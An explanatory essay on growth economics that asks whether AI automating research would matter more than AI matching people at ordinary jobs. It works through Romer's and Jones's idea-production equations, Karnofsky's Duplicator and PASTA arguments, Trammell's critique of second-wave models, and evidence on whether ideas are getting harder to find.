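# Why automating the production of ideas may matter more than matching humans at ordinary jobs

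## What is the argument for putting idea production first?

AI systems might match people first at ordinary jobs, such as driving, bookkeeping, nursing and building, or first at research. Some forecasters, economists and heads of AI companies think research matters more, although only a small part of the workforce does it, because new ideas raise everyone else's output and could also lead to more AI systems doing research, which would produce more ideas. Idea production means finding new knowledge that lets people make more from the same inputs. Much of it happens in laboratories, but a foreman who finds a quicker way to lay out an assembly line also produces an idea.

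Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, a critical essay from a research group that measures trends in AI, lists three people who lean towards the research-first view. Dario Amodei of Anthropic counts research in biology, neuroscience and economics as three of the five ways AI could do good. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind talks of curing all diseases and solving energy. Sam Altman of OpenAI expects AI to spread through the whole economy much as the transistor did, but says its effect on science is likely to "surpass everything else". According to the essay, nobody had backed the view with a rigorous economic argument. The outline below draws one from growth theory and a series of blog posts from 2021.

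1. Ideas are nonrival: once someone has found an idea, any number of people can use it at once.
2. Lasting growth in living standards comes from new ideas, because adding more machines under old methods brings less and less.
3. The people who can find new ideas are scarce, and their number grows slowly.
4. AI researchers could be copied, and some of their discoveries would make it cheaper to run more of them.
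5. Automating research would therefore remove the limit on its own growth.

These steps describe a feedback loop in which new ideas lead to more researchers, who then find more ideas, but they don't establish how fast growth would be. Growth may accelerate, hold steady or slowly fade, depending on how much harder each new idea is to find than the last. The steps also don't establish that automating research would matter more than automating ordinary jobs, since firms could copy an AI bookkeeper just as cheaply as an AI chemist.

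### Why ideas differ from machines

A bread recipe is nonrival, meaning that any number of bakeries can use it at once, whereas an oven is rival because only one bakery can use it at a time. Jones (2004) argues in *Growth and Ideas* that nonrivalry makes increasing returns to scale likely. If a bakery opens a second branch with the same number of ovens, bakers and sacks of flour, it can bake twice as much bread without anyone inventing the recipe again. If someone also improves the recipe, output more than doubles, and finding the improvement takes no more work when two million bakeries use it than when two do.

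Economists track such improvements through total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. If a baker discovers that dough left overnight needs less kneading, the same staff and ovens can produce more loaves, so the bakery's TFP rises. Buying another oven may also yield more loaves, but it adds to capital and leaves TFP unchanged. Epoch AI cites official American statistics in which TFP grew by about 0.8% a year from 1988 to 2022, while output per unit of labour grew by about 1.9%. Around half of that 1.9% came from giving each worker more capital. Ideas are therefore not the only source of growth over a few decades, and premise 2 depends on the word "lasting".

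Capital has diminishing returns. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, asks the reader to imagine giving a billion excellent laptops to the workers who would gain most from them, which would raise output. A second billion would still help somewhat, but after ten billion, another billion would add little because every laptop needs a person to use it.

The strength of this limit depends on the elasticity of substitution (θ), which measures how easily one input replaces another. It is high for mixers and kneading hands, because a mixer can take over most of a baker's kneading, and close to zero for ovens and loaders, because an oven bakes nothing unless someone loads it. When θ is below 1, the scarcer input limits total output. Epoch AI cites an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. At that value, if wages start at 60% of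 income, the standard constant-elasticity formula implies that adding unlimited machines to a fixed workforce would raise output to at most about 3.3 times its starting level.

### The Duplicator

Better ideas get around that ceiling, but somebody has to find them. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), built his argument on the scarcity of people who can. In *The Duplicator* (2021), he asks what would happen to the economy if people could make instant copies of themselves, as a boy does with a machine in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes*. The copies are adults with the original's skills and memories, and each costs something to make.

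Part of the gain would come from copying people whose time is scarce. Copies of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for the gene-editing method CRISPR, could run the experiments she has no time for and specialise in fields she never entered. Karnofsky puts more weight on a feedback loop in which more ideas lead to more output, more output supports more people, and more people have more ideas. He holds that this loop drove growth for most of history, as greater output let people raise more children. It broke with the demographic transition, when families that grew richer began to have fewer children, so new ideas still raised incomes but no longer increased the population. A duplicator would restore the loop by allowing extra output to support more people again, this time as copies.

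In his worked example, 100 people produce 100 units of goods a year and have five ideas, which together raise productivity by 5%. Every 10 units are enough to make one new copy, so the next year 110 people make 1.05 units each, or 115.5 units in all. If ideas keep pace with the number of people, output grows by 15.5% in the first year, 38% in the tenth and 146% in the fifteenth. The calculation relies on ideas being nonrival, since each one raises everyone's output by the same percentage however large the population is.

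The example also assumes that the thousandth idea is as easy to find as the first. Karnofsky concedes in a footnote that a larger population speeds up progress only if it grows faster than the difficulty of finding ideas. The economists' equation for ideas expresses this condition precisely.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, so each doubling takes as long as the one before. In hyperbolic growth the rate keeps rising, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010), a philosopher's analysis of runaway machine intelligence, quotes a stylised example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In it, computers double in speed after every two years of work by their designers. Once the designers are programs running on those computers, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, and the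 next two take six months and three months. The table compares this series with exponential growth that has the same first step.

| Doubling | Size afterwards | Exponential: this doubling takes | Exponential: total time | Hyperbolic: this doubling takes | Hyperbolic: total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| 2nd | 4 | 2 years | 4 years | 1 year | 3 years |
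| 3rd | 8 | 2 years | 6 years | 6 months | 3.5 years |
| 4th | 16 | 2 years | 8 years | 3 months | 3.75 years |
| 10th | 1,024 | 2 years | 20 years | about 34 hours | just under 4 years |

With t in years and a starting size of 1, the exponential path is 2^(t/2) and the hyperbolic path is 4/(4 − t), which has no finite value at t = 4. The same thing happens whenever each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took, even if that fraction isn't one half. If the first doubling takes T years and the fraction is q, infinitely many doublings fit into T/(1 − q) years. If T is 2 and q is 0.9, that is 20 years.

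Chalmers notes that nothing physical can follow such a curve to its end. Karnofsky likewise expects growth to stop at limits such as the supply of atoms and energy. Before then, he thinks the economy could double every year or even every month. By comparison, Davidson reports that world output now takes about 30 years to double and took roughly 3,000 years ten thousand years ago, though the data for that period are very uncertain. He reserves the term "explosive growth" for growth of 30% a year, which doubles output every two to three years.

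### From copied people to copied software

In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, a later post in the same series, Karnofsky replaces the duplicator's copied people with AI, which, unlike people, can be copied on any computer. He describes a Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement, or PASTA: AI that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. PASTA might be a single system, but he thinks it is more likely to emerge from many systems with separate roles, with some writing papers, some criticising factory designs, and others managing the rest. Engineers could make copies for a single job or run them at different speeds, and the systems would look for cheaper ways to make more of themselves.

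Computers already helped with research in 2021 without setting off such a loop. Karnofsky says this is because they could not do everything needed to have new ideas and make cheaper copies, so the pace of progress still depended on people.

The statistician I. J. Good offered a precursor to this argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He reasoned that a machine far better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". Chalmers quotes Good's claim that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

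AI systems no better than human researchers would be enough for PASTA, because the acceleration comes from the growing number of systems. Karnofsky thinks they might also improve themselves beyond human level, but his argument doesn't depend on it. He also wants to avoid the debate over "artificial general intelligence", AI that can do whatever a person can, and says that something narrower would be enough.

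It is unclear how much narrower automating idea production is than automating ordinary jobs, because "all the human work needed" covers a lot. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, from October 2021, Karnofsky named full automation as the weakest point of his own series. AI that did 99% of the work might propose experiments but not run them, or run them but fail to get regulatory clearance, and the remaining 1% could then hold everything back. Even complete automation might have to wait for slow real-world experiments. He answers that the automation could at least stay within a small set of activities. AI that kept improving computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots and space probes might be enough for explosive growth in energy, materials and computing power. He admits that he has not shown how each of these steps would work without people. His answer also weakens the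 claim to narrowness, since AI would be doing a fair amount of ordinary work in mines and factories.

### The two cases to compare

AI that matched people at every task would match them at research too, so it would trivially win a comparison with AI that only did research. A more useful comparison is between two scenarios, only one of which has AI doing research. Under *general task parity*, AI does the tasks of every ordinary job as well as people do, while people still do all the research. Under *automated research*, AI does all the research, including the experiments, while people still do every other job, such as farming, driving, teaching and building what the AI invents.

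Neither case is likely to occur in pure form, because people doing ordinary work come up with ideas as they learn on the job, and research includes a lot of ordinary work. Epoch AI reviewed 14 tasks of medical scientists from an American occupational survey and judged that abstract reasoning alone would suffice for only six. The most important task on the list, handling toxic materials safely, was not one of them. Epoch infers that AI would take over much routine work before it could do a researcher's whole job. This forecast rests on Epoch's own judgement of the tasks, and it concerns which ability would come first rather than which would change more if we had only one. Epoch concedes that AI able to fully automate research would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth, even if it were used for nothing else.

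The case for general task parity is also strong. It starts from the labour share, the part of income paid to labour. If a bakery has £100 left after paying for flour, and pays £60 in wages and £40 to the owners of the ovens and the shop, its labour share is 0.6. In competitive markets the labour share also equals the elasticity of output with respect to labour, which is the percentage by which output rises when labour rises by 1%. Epoch AI puts that elasticity at about 0.6 for the United States, and argues from the size of the wage bill that ordinary work is worth far more than research.

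Parity would also weaken premise 2. In Davidson's example, extra laptops stopped adding to output because there was nobody left to use them. If AI can use the laptops, it can supply a worker for each new machine, and wealth can pay for machines that produce more wealth. In the growth models, θ between capital and labour rises above 1, and accumulating capital can keep raising output without new ideas. Davidson finds that models with both goods production and idea discovery fully automated predict explosive growth for realistic parameter values. If either one alone is automated, the models predict it for some realistic values but not others. Because AI doing ordinary jobs would also create a feedback loop, the existence of a loop is not enough to justify putting research first. The case also needs estimates, especially of how many more ideas a larger research effort would find.

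## How do economists model the production of ideas?

Economists describe idea production with an equation that links research effort to growth in technology. They write technology as A and usually measure it with total factor productivity (TFP). Research effort, R, is the number of people looking for new ideas, sometimes weighted by their education.

### Romer's equation

Paul Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990), which later won him a Nobel Prize, has technology growing according to

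dA/dt = δ · R · A

Here dA/dt is the amount of technology gained per year, and δ is a constant that measures how productive researchers are. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, δ · R. If 1,000 researchers raise technology by 1% a year, the same number would still raise it by 1% a year a century later, and 2,000 would raise it by 2%.

A appears on the right-hand side because researchers build on what others have found. Romer compares an engineer working today with one who worked 100 years ago and had the same schooling. Today's engineer gets more done because she can draw on the problems solved since then. Patents don't prevent this, since the inventor of a widget can stop others from selling it but not from studying the patent and learning from it.

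In Romer's equation, a researcher's output rises in exact proportion to A, and he acknowledged that this makes unbounded growth "more like an assumption than a result of the model". If past ideas helped less than proportionally, people would move from research into manufacturing and growth would slow. He chose exact proportionality partly because it simplified the algebra and partly because he saw no sign in recent history that research opportunities were shrinking. He also held the population and its stock of skills fixed, so the model did not have to deal with a growing number of researchers.

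### Jones's objection

Under Romer's equation, the growth rate keeps rising if the number of researchers, R, keeps growing. *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones 1995) argued that the record of industrial economies contradicts this. The number of scientists and engineers doing research in the United States had grown more than fivefold since the early 1950s, but TFP growth had not risen. Under Romer's equation, a fivefold increase would have raised a growth rate of 1% a year to 5%.

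Jones kept the framework and loosened the exponents. In the notation of Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, the equation is

dA/dt = R^λ · A^(1−β)

The constant δ has gone, because a suitable choice of units for A absorbs it.

R^λ is the contribution of current research. The exponent λ accounts for the overlap between researchers working in parallel. When two teams race to the same discovery, the second adds little. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of discovery if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ is 0.5.

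A^(1−β) is the effect of past discoveries, where β is the difficulty of new ideas. Its meaning is clearest for the growth rate, g, which comes from dividing both sides by A:

g = R^λ / A^β

When β is 0, A has no effect on the growth rate, and if λ is also 1, the equation is the same as Romer's. When β is 1, a fixed group of researchers adds the same absolute amount to technology each year, which is a shrinking percentage of a growing total. When β is above 1, the absolute amount shrinks too. Jones infers from the American data that β is about 3 if λ is 1. With β at 3.1, each time technology doubles, keeping growth at the same percentage rate takes about 8.6 (2^3.1) times as many researchers.

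### Steady growth

For g to stay constant, the top and bottom of that fraction must grow at the same rate. The growth rate of a power is the exponent times the growth rate of the thing raised to it. The top therefore grows at λ times the growth rate of research effort, and the bottom at β times g. Setting them equal gives

λ · (growth rate of R) = β · g

g = (λ/β) · (growth rate of R) = r · (growth rate of R)

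The ratio r = λ/β is the returns to research. With λ = 1 and β = 3.1, r is 0.32. If research effort grows by 4% a year, technology grows by 0.32 × 4%, or about 1.3% a year. Research effort then doubles roughly every 17 years, and technology improves by about 25% with each doubling.

An economy that starts off this path moves back towards it. If technology grows faster than 1.3% a year, the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster than the number of researchers, and growth slows. If technology grows more slowly than that, the reverse happens and growth picks up. Jones compares this to the Red Queen's race in *Through the Looking-Glass*, where it takes all the running you can do to stay in the same place.

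In some versions of the model, the economy may not return smoothly to the path. Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues (2026), in *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles*, add the assumption that knowledge goes out of date. If existing knowledge also makes discovery hard enough, new ideas can fail to replace those that go out of date. The stock of knowledge then falls, discovery gets easier again, and the economy may swing between high and low innovation. They use the parameter values behind their more complex cycles to stress-test the theory, not to estimate any real economy.

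### If research effort stops growing

Suppose that the number of researchers stops growing today, at a time when technology is growing by 1.3% a year. With R fixed, every 1% rise in A cuts the growth rate by about β%, which means

dg/dt = −β · g²

g(t) = g₀ / (1 + β · g₀ · t)

where g₀ is the starting growth rate and t is in years. After 50 years, with β at 3.1, the denominator is 1 + 3.1 × 0.013 × 50, or about 3, so growth has fallen to about 0.4%. The table sets this path beside one on which research effort keeps growing by 4% a year.

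| Years from now | TFP growth, research frozen | TFP level, research frozen | TFP level, research still growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.9% | 1.12 | 1.14 |
| 25 | 0.6% | 1.25 | 1.38 |
| 50 | 0.4% | 1.43 | 1.92 |
| 100 | 0.3% | 1.68 | 3.67 |

If research effort stops growing, technology still improves, but it takes about 190 years to double and roughly another 1,600 to double again. If research effort keeps growing, each doubling takes 53 years. The two paths are hard to tell apart for the first decade, so a country that stopped adding researchers might not notice the slowdown for some time.

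### Levels and growth rates

Suppose a government tries to speed up growth by doubling the share of the workforce in research from 1% to 2% and holding it there, while the workforce grows as before. With λ at 1, technology growth jumps at once from 1.3% to 2.6%. The extra discoveries then make further ones harder to find. By the formula in Jones's 2022 article, about half of the extra growth is gone after ten years, and growth eventually returns to 1.3%. Technology stays about 25% higher than it would otherwise have been. Economists call this lasting gain a level effect, whereas a growth effect would be a permanently higher growth rate.

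A level effect can still be large and can take a very long time to arrive. Jones calculates how long an economy would take to get halfway back from 2% growth to a steady rate of 1%. It would take 14 years if β is 3 and 203 years if β is 0.2. In the second case, nobody alive at the start could tell the level effect from permanently faster growth.

The share of people doing research cannot rise forever. If it starts at 1% of the workforce, it can grow at most a hundredfold, which would require everyone to do research and leave nobody to produce goods. With r at 0.32, that increase would eventually make technology 4.4 times as advanced. Once the share stops rising, research effort can grow only as fast as the population. Long-run growth in technology is then r times population growth, or about 0.3% a year if the population grows by 1% a year.

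This is why economists call the theory "semi-endogenous". Growth is endogenous in that it comes from research inside the model, but its long-run rate depends on population growth, which comes from outside. In Jones's view, better education doesn't remove the limit. Each extra year of schooling makes a researcher more productive, but people can't keep adding years, so the gains stop once everyone has 20 years of it.

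Romer's equation assumes that ideas generate new ideas in exact proportion to their number. Jones's model instead relies on steady population growth, which also means that something grows in proportion to itself. Jones argues that reproduction does work this way, as when bacteria double every 20 minutes while food lasts, whereas nothing comparable ties the discovery of new ideas to the number of old ones. Machines able to do research would make the growth of ideas less dependent on population.

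### What happens as populations stop growing

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year since 1950, and Jones attributes only 0.3 percentage points of that to population growth. He attributes 0.7 points to the rising share of people in research, 0.5 to longer schooling, 0.3 to a better match between people and jobs (mainly because discrimination against women and Black Americans declined), and 0.2 to more people working. All of these sources except population growth must eventually level off, and schooling largely has already. The theory therefore implies that growth will slow markedly, though not when.

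Jones describes the calculation as back-of-the-envelope. He assumes returns to research of one third and infers how fast the research share must have grown, because the data aren't sufficient to estimate both. Official figures also miss a good deal of research. For example, they rarely count the effort that goes into starting a new kind of firm.

Research effort already appears to be growing more slowly. Research employment in the United States grew by 3.4% a year from 1981 to 2003 and by 2.1% a year from 2003 to 2018. Across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, the rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. Including China and Russia removes most of the slowdown, but it is unclear how much Chinese research was advancing the frontier and how much was catching up with it. Birth rates also suggest slower growth. Women in high-income countries had 1.7 children on average between 2015 and 2020, below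 the roughly 2.1 needed to keep a population stable.

A shrinking population would be worse than a stable one. If the number of researchers stays fixed, technology keeps rising, however slowly. If the number falls by a steady percentage each year, Jones shows that technology approaches a ceiling. With λ at 1, β at 3.1 and growth starting at 1.3%, a 1% annual fall in researchers would put the ceiling at about 1.7 times today's level. Even under Romer's equation, in which ideas never get harder to find, the ceiling would be about 3.7 times today's level. Jones calls this outcome the "empty planet", where living standards stagnate while the population dwindles.

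Jones doesn't think stagnation is near. Fewer than 10 million of the world's more than 7 billion people are full-time researchers, and that number might rise threefold or even sevenfold as China, India and other countries grow richer. If returns to research are one third, a threefold rise would eventually raise living standards by 44%, and a sevenfold rise by 91%. Jones thinks this could add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to annual growth over a century, which would delay the slowdown but not change the long-run growth rate.

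### Spreading research over more products

Other economists accept Jones's evidence but explain it differently. In their models, called second-wave endogenous growth, a larger population works on a larger number of products. Young (1995), in *Growth Without Scale Effects*, gives the example of contraceptives. A bigger market may support more types of contraceptive, and people benefit from the choice. But if each type needs its own research to keep improving, the extra researchers do not make any one type improve faster.

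Suppose that 1,000 researchers work on 100 products, ten to each, and that ten researchers can improve a product by 1% a year indefinitely. If the population doubles, and the numbers of researchers and products double with it, each product still has ten researchers and still improves by 1% a year. Research effort has doubled without raising growth, which is the pattern Jones found, even though ideas haven't become harder to find.

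The number of products rises with the population because inventors have to recover their costs. In Romer's model, as in these later ones, a firm pays to design a product and earns the money back by selling it for more than each unit costs to make. That requires some monopoly power, so a newcomer does better to introduce its own product than to improve someone else's. A larger population provides a larger market, which can support more such firms.

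Second-wave models differ from Jones's in two ways that matter for AI. First, growth can continue at a steady rate without population growth. Second, doubling the share of people in research raises growth permanently, rather than for a few decades, because it puts twice as many researchers on each product.

Jones (1998), in *Growth*, points out that both results hold only if the number of products rises in exact proportion to the population. If it rises more slowly, each product gets more researchers over time, and growth accelerates with population as in Romer's model. If it rises faster, each product gets fewer researchers over time, improvement of existing products gradually stops, and long-run growth depends on the population again. The models also rely on Romer's assumption that improving a given product never gets harder.

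More recently, Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2026) have tried to do without that last assumption. In their model, firms find it harder and harder to improve a technology, and eventually run out of ideas and close. New firms then arrive with new technologies that have plenty of room for improvement, much as word processors replaced typewriters. Growth in the whole economy can stay constant even as research on each existing product becomes less productive. Evidence that it takes ever more researchers to improve a single product is therefore not enough, by itself, to decide between the two theories.

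### Trammell's objection

The choice of theory matters for forecasts about AI because nearly all of them assume Jones's. Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford, makes this point in *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, his summary of the paper *Endogenous Growth and Excess Variety*. He thinks progress per researcher has fallen mostly because ideas have become harder to find, but he worries that people who study the effects of AI settled on this view partly because Jones, its main proponent, happens to be interested in AI too. Many growth theorists still hold the second-wave view, so Trammell examined what it would imply for automation and found a problem that he says nobody had noted before.

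In these models, if ten researchers improve a product by 1% a year, twenty improve it by 2%. An economy with 1,000 researchers and 100 products could therefore double its rate of improvement by dropping half of the products and moving their researchers to the rest. Halving the range again would double the rate again, and continuing in this way would produce faster than exponential growth without adding researchers. People would have less variety, but the models also assume that enough of the old products can make up for a lack of new ones, since otherwise a fixed population with a fixed range of products would lose a lot by not having new ones. The gain in quantity therefore eventually outweighs the loss of variety.

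Taken literally, almost all second-wave models imply that an economy could produce infinite output in an arbitrarily short time by shrinking its range of products quickly enough. That result assumes that products can be divided without limit and that researchers can switch between them instantly. Trammell argues that even in a more realistic version, cutting the range and subsidising research on the remaining products would be enormously worthwhile. Any country, or even a large firm, could have tried this at any time. *The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* (2026), a Stanford working paper that makes the same case, estimates that under standard assumptions, permanently cutting variety back to early modern levels would be worth about as much as a one-off hundredfold jump in living standards.

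Economists can avoid this conclusion by assuming that people have less standard tastes, but Trammell finds that the assumptions then have to fit together in a suspiciously exact way. He sees two more general ways to keep the second-wave theory, which lead to different scenarios for automation.

Research on any single product may have such severely diminishing returns that its production cost can fall only so fast, however many people or machines work on it. Trammell finds this fairly believable, since perhaps no team, however large or brilliant, could double an assembly line's efficiency in five minutes. Young's model assumes such a limit and so escapes the objection, although the Stanford working paper calls the assumption empirically questionable. If the limit exists and AI automated both research and production, robots would build more robots, and each generation would be somewhat better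 at building the next. Suppose output at first grows by 10% a year and efficiency can improve by at most 2% a year. The growth rate would reach about 20% after 35 years and 40% after 70. It would keep rising without limit but, unlike in hyperbolic growth, would not become infinite at a finite date. Most of the growth would come from robots doing ordinary production work, and adding more AI researchers would not raise the 2% limit.

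In the other scenario, the economy has been that wasteful. Firms have devoted much of their research to duplicating what others had already invented, because each needed its own patent or trade secret, and consumers have gained little except more variety. AI researchers that coordinated well enough to concentrate on a few products could then bring extremely fast growth by themselves. They would not need to build anything, copy themselves, or be any smarter or more numerous than the human researchers of a few generations ago. This would be the strongest case for putting research ahead of ordinary work, but Trammell considers it much less plausible than a limit on how fast each product can improve.

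## Are ideas getting harder to find?

How much extra researchers can add to growth depends on β, the difficulty of new ideas. Bloom, Jones and colleagues made the best-known attempt to measure it in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They compared research effort with its results in computer chips, crops, medicine, individual firms and the American economy as a whole. Almost everywhere, effort rose steeply while progress held steady or slowed. They conclude that each percentage point of progress now takes far more research than it used to. Other economists explain this pattern differently, and their explanations matter for AI because some of the things that hold back human researchers would not hold back software.

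### Measuring effort and results

Research productivity here means the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. If 1,000 researchers once raised wheat yields by 2% a year and it now takes 2,000 to do the same, research productivity has halved.

This definition counts an idea as a percentage improvement. A breeder who adds one bushel per acre every year therefore has falling research productivity, because each added bushel is a smaller percentage of the yield. In the working-paper version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) concede that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

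"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" counts researchers by dividing spending on research by the average earnings of college graduates. A company that spends $1 billion when graduates earn $50,000 has 20,000 effective researchers. If it later spends $2 billion when graduates earn $100,000, it still has 20,000. The method includes money spent on laboratories and equipment, and it gives more weight to higher-paid researchers.

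For the whole economy, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures results by TFP growth and effort by American investment in "intellectual property products", mostly research and development (R&D) but also software, books, music and films. Between the 1930s and the 2000s, effort rose 23-fold, or 4.3% a year, while TFP growth fell by a little less than half. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 41, or 5.1% a year, although it rose slightly between the 1980s and the 1990s, when TFP growth recovered for a time.

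### How β follows from the decline

If λ is 1, Jones's equation for the growth rate is g = R/A^β. Dividing by R gives research productivity, 1/A^β, so each 1% rise in technology lowers research productivity by about β%. Rearranged,

β = (annual fall in research productivity) / (annual growth in technology)

The published estimate of 3.1 (the 2017 version had 3.4) corresponds to technology growth of about 1.65% a year, since research productivity fell by 5.1% a year and 5.1/1.65 is 3.1. At that rate, technology doubles in 42 years. Keeping growth steady over that time would take 8.6 times as many researchers, but research effort growing by 4.3% a year rises only about sixfold, so growth slowed.

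The calculation attributes the whole decline to ideas getting harder to find, not to researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ were 0.5, the same figures would give a β of about 1.8. Returns to research, r = λ/β, would fall only slightly, from 0.32 to 0.28. The data therefore give a more reliable estimate of r than of λ or β separately.

### Chips

Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows around 35% a year. To estimate the research behind it, Bloom and colleagues added up the R&D spending of more than 35 companies. They counted all spending by specialists such as Intel, but counted spending by conglomerates such as IBM in proportion to the share of their patents that concerned semiconductors.

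Doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Research productivity fell by 6.8% a year, faster than in the economy as a whole. Yet density grew by about 35% a year, so β for chips is only 6.8/35, or about 0.2, and r is about 5. Density rose more than three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014, which is more than 20 doublings, and each doubling took only about 15% more research effort than the one before.

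Bloom and colleagues suggest that research productivity fell so quickly in chips because research effort grew so quickly. Researchers used up the many easier discoveries in a few decades. Research productivity in a field can therefore fall steeply each year while the field still offers high returns.

Transistor density is not the same as economic value. In their 2019 online appendix, Bloom and colleagues also measured progress by TFP growth in semiconductor manufacturing. This gives a β of about 0.3 and a somewhat lower r, a little above 3, which is still about ten times the r for the whole economy.

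### Crops, medicine and firms

American yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. Bloom and colleagues compared this growth with two measures of research, one covering only work on better seed and a broader one that added crop protection, such as work against pests. Research productivity in corn fell by 9.9% a year from 1969 to 2009 on the narrower measure and by 6.2% on the broader one. It also fell for soybeans and wheat on both measures. For cotton, it fell on the narrower measure but rose by 1.3% a year on the broader one.

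For medicine, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" compares the years of life saved by falling death rates with the number of clinical trials published. Each cancer trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but with just over one in 2006. For breast cancer, the figure fell from about 16 years to less than one. Both ratios had been rising until the mid-1980s, so ideas in a field may get easier to find before they get harder. The size of the decline depends heavily on how research is measured. Between 1975 and 2006, research productivity for cancer fell by a factor of 4.8 if only trials count as research, but by a factor of only 1.2 if every publication on cancer counts.

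Drug companies' effective research effort rose ninefold after 1970, while the number of new drugs approved each year showed little trend. Research productivity had fallen by a factor of 11 by 2007, but approvals then picked up, and by 2014 the decline had narrowed to a factor of five.

These are selected cases, so Bloom and colleagues also examined companies listed on American stock markets. Among 469 firms followed over three decades, effective research effort rose by a factor of 3.8 and research productivity, measured by sales growth, fell by a factor of 9.2. Productivity rose at about one firm in eight. They left out any decade in which a firm's sales shrank, but when they counted those decades as 1% growth instead, productivity still fell by a factor of 7.9. Some of the decline could be because firms often grow more slowly as they mature.

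The table converts these estimates into returns to research, taking λ as 1.

| Field | Change in research productivity per year | β | r | Researchers needed for the same growth after one doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole economy | −5.1% | 3.1 | 0.32 | 8.6 times as many |
| Chip density | −6.8% | 0.2 | 5 | 1.15 times |
| Corn, seed research only | −9.9% | 7.2 | 0.14 | 147 times |
| Corn, with crop protection | −6.2% | 4.5 | 0.22 | 23 times |
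| Wheat, with crop protection | −3.3% | 3.7 | 0.27 | 13 times |
| Cotton, with crop protection | +1.3% | −0.9 | not defined | about half as many |
| Listed firms, by sales | −11.1% | 1.1 | 0.9 | 2.1 times |

Bloom and colleagues give no β for medicine because years of life saved are not a growth rate. The other rows aren't strictly comparable either, since doubling corn yields is a very different achievement from doubling transistor density.

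### Mismeasured effort and output

Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by dividing research spending by graduates' average pay. This could be inaccurate because graduates may be less able on average than when few people went to college. To allow for this, Bloom and colleagues assumed that pay for a graduate of constant ability had grown one percentage point a year faster than the official series, which lowered β for the whole economy to 2.5. Dividing research spending by national income per person instead gave 2.6. A simple count of American researchers rises about as much as the main measure of effort.

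Only enormous errors in measuring output could account for the whole decline in research productivity. TFP has grown by about 0.8% a year in recent decades. For research productivity to have stayed at its 1930s level, true growth would have to be around 41 times that, or 33% a year.

Smaller errors could still change β a lot. If official statistics had always captured only half of technological progress, research productivity would still have fallen by 5.1% a year, but technology would have grown by 3.3% a year. β would then be about 1.5, and r about 0.65 instead of 0.32. Ideas would still be getting harder to find, but a given increase in AI researchers' effort would produce twice the percentage gain in technology.

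A more fundamental objection is that productivity growth does not directly measure ideas. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) matched patents to nearly all private American firms with employees from 1977 to 2021. They examined separately whether research still yields patents and whether patents still yield growth.

Patents per dollar of R&D fell among listed firms, as earlier researchers had found, but rose among all firms. Two measures meant to capture quality also rose. These were citations by other firms and the number of "breakthrough" patents, whose wording differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones. When a firm raised its R&D by 1%, its patents rose by 0.26% at the start of the period and by 0.48% at the end. The link between a firm's patents and its growth in sales per worker did not weaken, but the growth left over after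 accounting for patents declined, especially after 2002. Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may be learning less from each other's ideas, and mention that regulation and market structure can also affect growth.

Data from Fort and colleagues cast doubt on Bloom's evidence from listed firms, whose share of patents fell from 63% to 55% over the period. Manufacturers' share of breakthroughs fell from 73% to 12%, so studies of manufacturing miss most recent breakthroughs. Fort and colleagues also object that an equation with a separate β for each field and period can fit any data, whereas Jones's equation has a single constant.

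The two sets of results conflict less than the titles suggest, because Fort and colleagues count patents while Bloom and colleagues look at growth rates. For example, if a country has 1,000 patents and 50 researchers who each add one a year, its stock of patents grows by 5% a year. If it later has 10,000 patents and each researcher adds two a year, ideas have become easier to find, but 5% growth now takes 500 new patents and therefore 250 researchers. If every patent adds the same amount of technology, this example fits Jones's equation with a β of 0.7. Exponential growth has become harder to sustain, though much less so than with a β of 3.1.

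Fort and colleagues note that patents are only some of the ideas in an economy, and that their estimates don't establish cause and effect. If they are right, AI systems doing research would probably find useful ideas more easily than Bloom's estimate implies, and those ideas would still raise firms' output. But faster research would not by itself fix whatever else has been slowing growth since 2002.

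### New products in place of exhausted ones

The second-wave theorists, who hold that a growing population spreads its research over more products, could answer Bloom's case studies differently. Improvements to corn and chips may be getting harder to find while new products keep appearing.

Bloom and colleagues anticipated two versions of this reply. In the first, improving any one product never gets harder, and extra researchers work on extra products. The decline in research productivity within corn and computer chips counts against this version. In the second, nobody can improve existing products, and all growth comes from inventing new ones. Research productivity for the economy as a whole should then have held steady, but it fell 41-fold.

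Neither test refutes the model by Aghion and colleagues, in which new product lines replace exhausted ones. In this model, research productivity falls within each line, but the number of lines grows in step with the population, so the economy can add researchers without growing faster. In *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, Trammell accepts this reply to Bloom's case studies. Bloom's firm data don't settle the matter either, because they include only firms that survived into a second decade and so leave out many of the newcomers that this theory relies on.

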